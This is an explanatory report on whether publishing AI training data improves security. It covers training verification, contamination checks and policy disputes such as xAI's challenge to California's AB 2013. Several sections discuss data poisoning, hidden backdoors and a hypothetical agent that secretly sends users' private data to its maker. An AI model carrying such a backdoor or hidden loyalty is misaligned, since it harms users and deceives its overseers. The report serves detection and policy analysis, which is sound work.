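**Data and weights are hard to interpret.** Programmers write code for other people to read, but training data is too large to inspect in depth, and nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its data or weights. This also hampers attackers, who can't be sure how poisoned data will affect a model.

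Zingg and colleagues conclude that people who use a fully open model still have to place significant trust in its developer. They also doubt that openness deters dishonest developers much, because deterrence depends on a real chance of being caught.

The objections about patching and third parties apply mainly to publishing weights. If a developer publishes the data but runs the model on its own servers, it can replace a flawed model for every user at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Data is also easier to correct than weights. Someone who finds a bad document in a public corpus can't remove its influence from existing models, but can warn everyone who plans to train on it. The difficulties of reproducing training and interpreting data, however, do weaken the case for publishing it.

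### Why published data can't vouch for the weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, data and code, and a sceptic with enough money repeats the training. The new weights will differ from the published ones even if the developer was completely honest. One cause is rounding. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. The order of the additions changes the result:

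(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 → 1.00 + 0.004 → 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) → 1.00 + 0.008 → 1.01

Real processors keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. The resulting rounding differences build up over many updates. The sceptic can't tell whether the weights differ because of rounding or because the developer also trained on a few hundred secret documents.

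#### Repeating the training exactly

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, avoid this problem by fixing the order of every calculation. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using a method that gives exactly the same result on different kinds of processor, including those in ordinary computers. They published the data, a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, and a hash for each step. An auditor can repeat a step and check that the result matches.

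At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 processor would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and almost two and a half years to repeat the whole run. They therefore want many volunteers to check different steps.

The method made training about five times slower than standard optimised software. If the same slowdown applied to the larger Olmo 3 model, its training would cost about $19 million instead of $3.8 million at the October 2026 deal price. The published audit also covers only pretraining, but much of what makes a model helpful or cautious comes from post-training.

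#### Checking a sample of the training

Other researchers try to verify training without repeating all of it. Reuel and colleagues describe an earlier method, proof-of-training-data, in which the developer gives a verifier the data, code and weights. A model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just seen, so one check is to test saved copies of the weights for traces of the order in which the model saw the data. But adding a few secret documents leaves the traces of the declared data intact, so the method can miss the small additions needed for a backdoor.

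In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use a different method. Software running alongside the training records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at each update. It also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, checking 1 percent of updates caught nearly all tampering on the scale that earlier poisoning studies had found effective. In the main speed tests, training took at most 19 percent longer.

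Those tests spread the tampering evenly over the training. If each update has a 1 percent chance of being repeated, the chance of catching a developer who tampers with k updates is:

1 − 0.99ᵏ

That is 95 percent for 300 updates but only 1 percent for a single update. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, which would fill less than a tenth of one typical OPEN-1B update. A developer could try packing the poison into one update, though it might not survive the rest of training. The system also assumes that the developer can't forge the results of a deliberately scrambled program that signs the records, so its guarantee is weaker than if anyone could repeat the calculation.

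#### Trusting the hardware instead

Zingg and colleagues describe attested training, in which the developer runs the training code inside a sealed part of the processor called a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures the code it loads and signs the measurement with a key certified by the manufacturer. The code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced to the report. Users can compare this signed report with the published files.

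Users no longer have to trust the developer's account of which data went into the model, but they do have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the sealed area. So far, researchers have shown this only for small models and fine-tuning.

Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust because they let someone prove a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. However, *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, reports that they remain too costly and difficult for routine training of large models.

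For now, users of the most advanced models can't verify which data produced the weights. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used the declared data, and that data could still contain a hidden backdoor.

### Finding test questions in the data

Test questions in the training data can inflate a model's scores. If the questions come from a safety test, the model could look safer than it is.

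Published data is very useful for finding test questions in a training corpus because inspectors know what they are looking for. They can search for each question, allowing for small differences in wording. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, also includes a unique string of characters in its files so that others can find copies. This fails if someone copies the questions without the string.

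When the data is private, outsiders mostly depend on the developer's own checks. Reuel and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta checked the training data of GPT-4 and Llama 2 for test questions and reported how these affected the scores. Outsiders can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that such methods can't reliably confirm this or rule it out.

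Outsiders can also check for contamination by writing a new test of the same difficulty. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, some models' scores dropped sharply. This method gives good evidence without access to the training data, but someone has to write new questions for every test.

Searching published data works best for finding test material that a developer included by accident. A developer who deliberately trained on the test could leave those files out of the release, and nobody could prove the omission by retraining the model.

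### Finding planted backdoors

Backdoors are harder to find because inspectors usually don't know the trigger or what the poisoned text looks like. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to read a corpus of 6 trillion tokens.

Software can help find poisoned documents, but false alarms are a problem. Suppose a corpus has 6 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a scanner catches all 250 but also wrongly flags one harmless document in 100,000. That would produce about 60,000 false alarms, so only one flagged document in 241 would be poisoned. Checking every flagged document at one minute each would take about 1,000 hours of work, which a large company or government could easily manage.

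The bigger difficulty is building a scanner that recognises the poison. Gibberish after a trigger phrase is easy to spot, but poison disguised as well as Draganov and colleagues' is harder to spot. Zingg and colleagues also cite work on hiding a harmful ability in encrypted form until a trigger appears, and a theoretical result that someone can plant a backdoor that even people with the weights can't detect.

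Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing the data and weights doesn't meaningfully help people detect poisoned models. That seems right for a first search through the data, but too pessimistic once someone has noticed strange behaviour. Inspectors who suspect a particular phrase can then find the documents that contain it and warn other developers who used the same source. The researchers themselves say that openness can speed up the response to an incident and help identify who is accountable for an insecure dataset. Publishing the data may not prove who planted the poison, since a dishonest developer can claim to have collected it by accident.

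Inspectors can also test the finished model. Some tests need only the model's answers, while others need its weights. Both kinds have detected bad behaviour in experiments, but they often fail when no specific input triggers it.

### Finding hidden loyalties

A developer could train a model to serve someone other than its users. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that secretly sends users' private data to the company that made it. This is the hardest case for openness because the developer controls the data, the training and the release. The developer can train on examples of disloyal behaviour, publish all the other data and truthfully say that each published file was part of the training data.

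Publishing the data can't rule this out unless someone also verifies that the model was trained on that data. Then the developer would have to include the disloyal examples in the published data and disguise them well enough to fool every inspector. That would be harder, but research on disguised poison suggests it is possible.

Published data is more useful if the company is honest but one of its employees isn't. An engineer might slip in examples that teach the model to write insecure code. The company would publish those examples along with the rest, and outsiders might find them even if its own reviewers had missed them. Post-training sets are the best place to look because they have a large influence on the model's behaviour and people can realistically read a sample of them.

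Publishing the training code helps too. A model can pick up bad behaviour from the selection or order of harmless documents, and inspectors can check the code for signs of such manipulation.

### Text written by other models

Much of the training data for fully open models comes from models that are not fully open. Zingg and colleagues report that the mathematics and programming examples in Nemotron's post-training data are largely answers written by models. One model wrote the answers used to shape Apertus's values, and another scored them, in part against a Swiss charter for AI. Olmo 3's training data includes reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released without its training data.

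Such text can pass on its writer's traits. A 2026 study in *Nature*, cited by Zingg and colleagues, found that the signals carrying these traits are hidden in the data, so an inspector could read every example and see nothing wrong. The developer might not know about the trait either, so even an honest release could spread it.

If developers published which model wrote each part of the data, people could at least trace a shared trait to its likely source. Zingg and colleagues count data as open only if the developer explains how any synthetic part was made, but that explanation doesn't show how the model that wrote the synthetic part acquired its traits. If that model's training data is private, users of the fully open model also have to place some trust in the other model's developer.

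### Inspecting data without publishing it

Developers can let people check a dataset without giving everyone a copy. The table compares the main options with full publication.

| Form of access | Risk it removes or reduces | Benefit it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Strangers can't easily copy the whole dataset to train or attack a model | Inspectors can look only for things they can describe |
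| Statistics on request | Strangers can't read hazardous passages or working passwords | Inspectors can't examine individual documents |
| Auditors bound to confidentiality | Attackers don't get the data unless an auditor leaks it | Few people look, and everyone else has to trust them |
| Partial release | Dangerous or valuable parts stay private | Outsiders can't check the withheld parts |
| Hash commitment | The developer reveals no content | Nobody can inspect anything until the developer shows them the files |

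#### Search tools

A search tool works well for finding test questions in training data, since inspectors know the wording. It is much less useful for finding an unknown backdoor. Even if the operator logs every search, it has to block searches for strings that look like passwords. An attacker could also use the tool to learn which websites a developer relies on, so it doesn't remove the poisoning risk.

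Running a search tool for a large corpus takes a lot of storage and computing power. The ROOTS tool covers 1.6 terabytes, while Reuel and colleagues mention a public dataset of English text that takes up 45 terabytes. Users also have to trust that the tool searches everything the developer used.

#### Confidential audits

Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could let a government or outside auditor examine its data under a confidentiality agreement and make unannounced checks on the model it serves. Reuel and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which outsiders see only the results of calculations that the data's owner has approved. This is similar to the trusted research environments proposed for virus data.

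Auditors can look for almost anything the public could, but there are fewer of them. Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing researchers by expertise may exclude people who would have made unexpected discoveries. A government's approval could also give the public false confidence. If the auditors can't confirm that the weights were trained on the data, they may have approved files that the developer never used.

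*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible remedy. The developer would send a full record of the training to a data centre that both sides trust, and the data centre would repeat parts of the training. Countries could use this to check each other's compliance with a deal like the one in AI 2040 without making the data public.

#### Partial release

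The value of a partial release depends on what the developer withholds. Outsiders lose little if they can't read a licensed newspaper archive, but much more if they can't read the preference data, which can strongly affect when a model refuses. A dishonest developer would also hide anything incriminating in the withheld part.

A publisher that removes dangerous items from already public data can disguise the removals, as LAION did. But Reuel and colleagues point out that such methods could undermine the public change records that let outsiders see how a developer handles its data.

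#### Hash commitments

A developer can publish a hash of its whole dataset before training begins. If a court or auditor later asks for the data, they can recompute the hash to check whether anyone has altered the files since it was published. But a matching hash doesn't show that the developer trained the model on those files.

Zingg and colleagues suggest adding a public source of random numbers. After the developer commits to the dataset, these numbers would decide which documents to use and in what order. If they selected half the documents, a developer that wanted to train on about 250 poisoned documents would have to plant about 500, giving inspectors more to find. The developer would still need to prove that it followed the selection, and random sampling could make the model worse.

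Auditors may eventually be able to check a dataset without seeing it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer cryptographically commits to the data and the weights, then proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data. Like other zero-knowledge methods, ZkAudit requires a lot of computation for large models.

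Liu and Sharma offer certificates that can show that particular test questions were absent from an open-weight model's training data, even if the developer keeps the data private. If the certificates prove hard to forge, users could check a model's test scores with them. But users couldn't use them to find a backdoor that they don't know how to describe.

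## Do companies and laws treat security as a reason to withhold data?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training method and "dataset construction". The company gave two reasons, the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. It gave both reasons for all the omissions in a single sentence, so readers couldn't tell which applied to the data, or what harm OpenAI expected from disclosing how it built the dataset.

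Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more important of the two reasons for the time being, and that safety would matter more as models became able to do serious harm. He called training data a kind of technology and said OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it kept the number of weights private. He was concerned about harm from a powerful model, so on this view publishing data is dangerous because it helps someone else build one.

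OpenAI had given a more specific reason in February 2019, when it withheld the full weights, training code and dataset of GPT-2, an earlier model. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released the full weights that November but never released the dataset. By then anyone could run the full model, so fear of its misuse can hardly explain why the dataset stayed private.

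### What companies say now

Mistral AI says on an undated help page that it keeps its training datasets private to protect its intellectual property and "maintain model quality". It doesn't mention security or explain how secrecy maintains quality.

Mistral has been much freer with weights than with data. NTIA, the US agency that consulted the public about open models in 2024, noted in its report that Mistral had released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control what circulates on it. A developer whose main fear was misuse would be more likely to publish the data and guard the weights. Mistral could still have a security reason that applies only to data, such as working passwords in the files, but it hasn't given one.

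Other developers describe their data briefly and don't explain why they give no more detail. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, reproduces everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral wrote about training data in the main documents released with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Each description is a few sentences at most. They list broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data, users' conversations and machine-written text, but name no datasets or websites.

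Fear of lawsuits is a plausible unstated reason. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors.

In the clearest recent cases, research groups and nonprofits withheld data because of a specific hazard. The *Deep Ignorance* team held back the biology documents its filter had rejected, and LAION removed links to abuse images from its index. Both withheld particular material whose danger they could describe, a much narrower step than keeping a whole training corpus secret.

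People who want to restrict weights usually explain how releasing them would cause harm. NTIA, for example, describes users removing a model's safeguards and sharing the altered copy. None of the company statements from 2025 or 2026 discussed here contains a comparable explanation of how publishing data would cause harm.

### A decline in transparency

Companies have become more secretive overall. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about how they build their main models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first index in 2023. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

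Twenty of the 100 questions are about data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data, three cover how the company processed it, and five cover its properties, including size, languages and whether outsiders can access it.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the test. The team rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It also had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

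The scores provide little evidence that companies keep data private for security reasons. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with xAI at 14. Three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. The index doesn't cover companies' motives, though, and a company could score badly on data for several reasons at once.

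### Different rules for weights and data

Governments and standard-setters have mostly treated weights as a security matter and data as a matter of copyright, privacy and consumer information.

| Rule or report | What it covers | Main purpose | Where security comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's 2024 report | Publicly available weights of powerful models | Advising the US government on risks and benefits | It is a main reason to consider restricting weights |
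| EU AI Act | A public summary of training content | Helping copyright holders and others enforce their rights | It isn't a stated reason for leaving data out of the summary |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level description of datasets | Informing consumers | Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt |
| Open Source AI Definition | Detailed information about the data | Letting people study and rebuild a system | It isn't the main reason for accepting a description instead of the data |

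#### The American report on weights

A 2023 presidential order required NTIA to study models with widely available weights, so its report was not meant to assess open data. To judge marginal risk, the report compares open weights with closed models and with other technologies such as search engines, and counts only the risk that future releases would add.

The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict the weights for now. The report's background chapter discusses training data mainly as something to document. The agency notes that developers can publish a data sheet explaining how they collected and labelled their data, whether or not they release the data.

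#### The European summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers who release a new general-purpose model in the European Union to publish a summary of its training content, using the European Commission's template. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The Act's explanatory text asks for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets.

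The Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattacks. The summary requirement has no exception for data that would be dangerous to describe.

The most specific part of the template is a list of the top 10 percent of internet domains, ranked by how much scraped text they supplied. An attacker trying to plant text in future training data could use this list to choose websites, but it would probably add little to what published corpora already show. Open Future expects different companies' lists to be nearly identical.

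#### California's description

AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the 12 topics the description must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), whether any of the material is under copyright, and how the developer cleaned the data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that developers don't have to publish weights, the model's architecture or the full datasets.

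The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies. Because these exemptions depend on a system's purpose, the developer of an ordinary chatbot can't leave something out on the grounds that describing the data would be dangerous, though a "high-level" summary would rarely need to include dangerous details.

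California's SB 53, a separate law on the most advanced models, shows how a security exception could work. Developers can remove material from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and justify the removal as far as they safely can (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). SB 53 covers safety plans and reports, so it doesn't apply to AB 2013's summaries. A similar rule for data would require a company citing security to say more than OpenAI did about GPT-4.

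#### The open-source definition

The Open Source Initiative accepts "data information" instead of the data itself, provided it is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Copyright was a central argument for this compromise. One participant in the organisation's online discussion explained that European law lets developers copy protected works under certain conditions to train AI, but doesn't let them put the copies online. If the definition had required full publication, a developer who had trained a model legally could have broken the law by publishing the copies to meet it.

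Using only works in the public domain wouldn't fully solve this, because copyright differs between countries and a dataset on the internet has to be legal in every country where people can download it. The same participant gave the example of the first version of Mickey Mouse, which anyone can now use in the United States but is still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty.

Another participant questioned whether most users needed the data. People who want to modify a model usually fine-tune its weights, and those who want to understand it have more use for information about the data than for the data itself. Security did come up in the drafting debate, in the forum post about OWASP's list of risks, but as a reason to publish the data.

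### xAI's case against AB 2013

The most detailed public argument for keeping data secret comes from a lawsuit by xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In January it filed *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), asking the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued.

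The harm xAI names in the motion is that rivals would copy its methods. It argues that developers compete partly by finding sources that others have missed. For example, a company building a legal model might use less obvious collections of legal documents in addition to the court websites that everyone uses. If it had to reveal those collections, competitors would immediately get them. The size of xAI's datasets and the way it cleans them would also show rivals what their own training lacked.

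The motion describes at length how xAI guards its data, with confidentiality agreements, restricted access and simulated break-ins. These measures matter legally because information is a trade secret only if its owner tries to keep it secret. The company doesn't argue that disclosure would help criminals, terrorists or a hostile government. It could have argued that a list of sources that helps a competitor might also help a foreign military project, though the project would still need to get the data and train a model on it.

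#### The legal grounds

xAI bases its challenge on three parts of the US Constitution:

- **Property.** The government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property, and xAI says that forced publication would destroy their value.
- **Free speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely fitted to it.
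- **Vagueness.** A law must give fair notice of what it requires. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

Security comes up in the case as part of xAI's free-speech argument. The company says the exemptions show that California thinks training data for security, aviation and military systems is important enough to keep secret, and that favouring these purposes discriminates between viewpoints. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak, because an exemption based on a system's purpose doesn't obviously favour anyone's opinions.

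#### The first ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but Mondaq reports that he found xAI's claims "generalized" because the company hadn't shown how its datasets differed from competitors'.

He treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use a model. Commercial speech has less protection than other speech. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on free speech. He also found too little evidence so far to conclude that the law was probably too vague. The ruling leaves all three questions open.

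#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the main briefs. California argues that the summaries are factual product information, which the state can require under a less demanding test, and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

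As Swift (2026) describes the dispute, xAI thinks the law requires companies to disclose something like the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters think it requires something like an ingredient label.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in July with 28 scholars and civil-society groups. The brief argues that many buyers have practical uses for information about training data. A financial adviser needs to know whether a model has learned from confidential market information, and a hospital needs to know whether a model's training data covered younger patients as well as older ones. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief for the same side, which argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems and that transparency laws can loosen that control.

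Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who both work for the nonprofit that filed the brief, also make a public safety argument for disclosure. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, they cite the discovery of abuse images through LAION's index. Their example supports publishing data more strongly than it supports AB 2013, because the summaries that law requires couldn't have revealed the images. Once the problem was known, however, people could have used summaries to identify other models trained on LAION-5B.

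The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

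Sokhansanj warns that xAI's free-speech theory, if it succeeded, would also threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws have more to do with safety than AB 2013 does, since they require developers of advanced models to disclose how they manage serious risks.

### How developers have complied

Companies have found AB 2013 easy to respond to, and perhaps easy to satisfy. OpenAI and Anthropic posted descriptions without going to court. OpenAI's description covers its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. As a precaution, xAI posted a short description that it says contains no trade secrets.

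These answers are so general that a company can hardly lose its secrets by publishing them, which weakens xAI's case. They also weaken the law, because a reader learns almost nothing from them. California could demand more detail, but AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair business practices, and there appear to be no reported cases of this kind over a summary.

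In Europe, small teams have produced better summaries of their training data than large companies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded the five summaries they could find by March 2026. Four passed, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and Apertus got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

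They found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed a voluntary code promising to publish one. Cost is a poor excuse, since university researchers can produce a summary. The summaries that passed are also evidence against the idea that a summary is dangerous in itself, although the teams that wrote them had less to hide because they were already committed to openness.

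Open Future suggests two other motives. Companies may have been waiting for someone else to go first, because the Commission couldn't penalise anyone until August 2026. They may also be reluctant to admit that they all pretrain on much the same public material. The second suggestion contradicts xAI's claim that unusual sources give it an advantage, but both could be partly right, because companies can share most of their pretraining text and still differ in the licensed and post-training data they value most.

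The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, it didn't appear to have announced a fine or a formal case over a missing summary. Companies may have published summaries since March, so the survey by Blankvoort and colleagues can't show how many comply now.

### Do the required disclosures achieve their aims?

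In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that laws of this kind fail in three ways, which they call gaps in specification, enforcement and impact.

The specification gap is a mismatch between a law's purpose and what it makes developers disclose. Shen and colleagues separate documentation, which describes the data, from access to the data itself. AB 2013 and the European summary rule require only documentation. An illustrator can read that a company trained on "publicly available images", but can't find out whether her drawings were among them. For that, she would need at least a way to search the data.

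The same mismatch affects security, although neither law was written mainly with security in mind. Inspectors can't find leaked test questions or hidden backdoors by reading a summary. Documentation helps most after someone has found a problem elsewhere. For example, when a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, users of a model can tell whether to worry if the summary names its datasets, but not if it describes them only as "public internet data".

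The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring a disclosure and making sure it is true. A regulator can check a food label by testing the food, but nobody can reliably check a training data disclosure by testing the model, because the model may have learned from a text without ever repeating it. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that the listed data was used and checking that the list is complete. Checking completeness is much harder, because the inspector has to guess what might be missing. A developer could therefore leave out an embarrassing or dangerous source with little chance of being caught, unless an employee or supplier complained.

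The impact gap remains even if a summary is detailed and accurate, because someone still has to act on it. Earlier research on other kinds of mandatory disclosure found that most people neither understand nor use the information. Companies can also publish documents that make them look open without changing how they operate.

xAI makes a similar point in court when it says that consumers care about how well a model performs and only competitors would study its data. Shen and her colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They want lawmakers to decide what each disclosure is for and then require enough detail to achieve it, or to support research into ways of checking data without revealing it. The first option would bring the law closer to requiring access to the data itself, where security objections are more plausible than they are for a short summary. Developers could then reasonably ask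 to withhold particular files, such as laboratory measurements on dangerous viruses, for which researchers have already proposed graded access.
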